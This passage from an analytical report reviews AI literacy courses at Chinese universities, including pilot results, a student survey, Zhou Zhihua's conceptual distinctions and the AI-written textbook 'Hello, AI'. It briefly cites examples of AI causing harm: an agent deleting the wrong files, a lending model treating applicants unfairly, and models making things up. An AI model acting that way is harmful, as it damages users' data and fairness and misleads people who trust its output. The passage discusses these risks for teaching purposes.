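That textbook, 人工智能通识基础（理工农医）, comes from Zhejiang University Press and is not one of Wu's two university textbooks. The syllabus doesn't name the book's authors, so Wu may have contributed to it. Levels B and C also have their own books. Qi Yu, a brain-computer interface researcher, wrote three chapters for level B, and the team asked social science students to circle whatever they couldn't understand. Wu probably influenced these courses more than the reading lists show, because he was dean of the undergraduate school and attended classes with the university's inspectors. Peking University's page lists 10 modules and 63 knowledge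 points for the general course, close to the 10 and 61 in the 101 Plan syllabus, so the planners may have started from his team's work. Level A now has 13 modules.

### Results of the pilot

Gong and colleagues interviewed three teachers, two of whom had designed the courses, and two students about the pilot. They also studied seven course documents and 246 student questionnaires. More than 70 per cent of the students who answered the questionnaire found the course helpful for their AI literacy, and 29 per cent found it very helpful. Teachers reported that many students didn't know how much they already knew about AI and chose a level that was too hard or too easy.

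Most students hoped to learn technical skills and apply them in their own fields. Fewer than half were interested in taking a greater part in society or thinking more creatively. The researchers concluded that most students still saw AI literacy as knowledge of tools, with little connection to ethics or human values. The pilot's listed objectives were also about algorithms, tools and applications, so students may have learned this view from the course or already held it.

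The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it didn't test students before and after the course and had no comparison group. The students judged their own progress, and the published results include no measure of what they learned about ethics. Some of the researchers had also helped design or teach the courses. The finding about students' narrow interests is somewhat more credible than the favourable ratings, since the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

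### What every student should learn about AI

Wu's public remarks in 2025 were mostly about using AI. In Xinhua's *Chinese universities boost, broaden AI courses amid tech boom* (2025), he described AI as a universal technology for study, research and work, and said everyone should learn to use it. Three months later he told Ji Yuya that universities should teach what society needs, and predicted that the general courses would lead to more interdisciplinary work. He didn't discuss risks in either article. This is only weak evidence of his priorities, because reporters choose what to quote and both articles were about the growth of AI courses. The evidence is also more than a year old.

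A People's Daily Online commentary, *当AI成为“标配”，大学该教什么* (2026), cites a survey of 1,953 undergraduates at more than 400 Chinese universities, in which 99 per cent used AI tools. Over 60 per cent were unsure what counted as reasonable use, and fewer than 30 per cent said their university offered systematic AI courses. The commentary doesn't identify the survey or explain how the researchers chose the students. If the figures are roughly right, students need more help checking AI's output and deciding when not to use it.

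Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher and vice-president of Nanjing University, wants general courses to begin by correcting misconceptions. He spoke at a forum in 2026, and the organisers summarised his talk in the Jiangsu Association of Higher Education's *2026年高校人工智能通识教育高质量发展论坛暨师资能力提升研修班会议内容摘编* (2026). The summary may not reproduce his exact words. Zhou wanted students to understand four distinctions:

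- "strong" AI, which would be conscious and match or exceed human intelligence, and "weak" AI, which performs particular tasks;
- AI as a loose name for almost any new technology, and AI as the study of its own algorithms;
- research on AI itself, and the application of AI in other fields;
- the science of intelligence, which asks what intelligence is, and AI, which builds systems.

Zhou warned against assuming that more powerful systems are closer to strong AI. Large models outperform people at many tasks, but he did not consider this evidence of consciousness. He said most researchers want to make tools rather than create life.

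This is a useful correction for students who think that a fluent chatbot must have feelings, but it is less useful as an introduction to safety, because a system can cause harm without being conscious. A lending model can treat applicants unfairly, and an AI agent can delete the wrong files. A student who learned only that today's AI is a tool might wrongly conclude that people will always have it under control. The summary doesn't attribute that conclusion to Zhou, but risk is not one of his four distinctions.

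Other teachers at Nanjing University do cover ethics. The university's general course has a required lecture on AI and human society, and Wang Chongjun described a separate ten-class course on data ethics, including privacy and algorithmic bias. Wang criticised general AI courses for putting tools before thinking and technology before the humanities, and suggested that students debate from the positions of different people affected by AI. Fang's slides include the example of a broader University of Exeter course that covers AI in war, deepfakes, superintelligence and existential risk.

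Shanghai Jiao Tong University has taken another approach in *Hello, AI* (2026), an introductory book for people who can't program. According to the book, the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text on 2 September 2026, the day of its public release, and the course's lecturer, Zhu Yanmin, reviewed it. The book has 14 chapters and six supplementary topics. No chapter title contains the word "ethics" or "safety", but chapter 10 is about why models make things up, chapter 14 is about working with AI, and one supplementary topic covers training a model "from data to alignment".

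The opening chapters also discuss safety. The first explains that a model's confident tone doesn't show that it is accurate. It also discusses responsibility, using the examples of a doctor who signs a diagnosis and a judge who delivers a verdict. According to the book, people keep these duties because society has chosen that they should, not because of a technical limit. The glossary entry on agents recommends restricted permissions and human confirmation because an agent's actions have consequences. The third chapter gives the example of a fixed rule that makes an agent ask before deleting anything.

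Wu's 2024 textbook covers safety in a separate chapter, while *Hello, AI* connects it with everyday use. This suits the readers of *Hello, AI*, most of whom will never defend a classifier against an attack but will have to decide whether to trust an answer or let an agent act for them. However, a lecturer who wants to set one reading on safety would have to collect it from several chapters.

*Hello, AI* also tells readers in its first chapter that a language model wrote the text, and asks them to look for places where it avoids a difficulty or sounds suspiciously confident. This exercise is useful because Zhu had at most four days to review about 200 pages before the university produced the PDF edition on 6 September.
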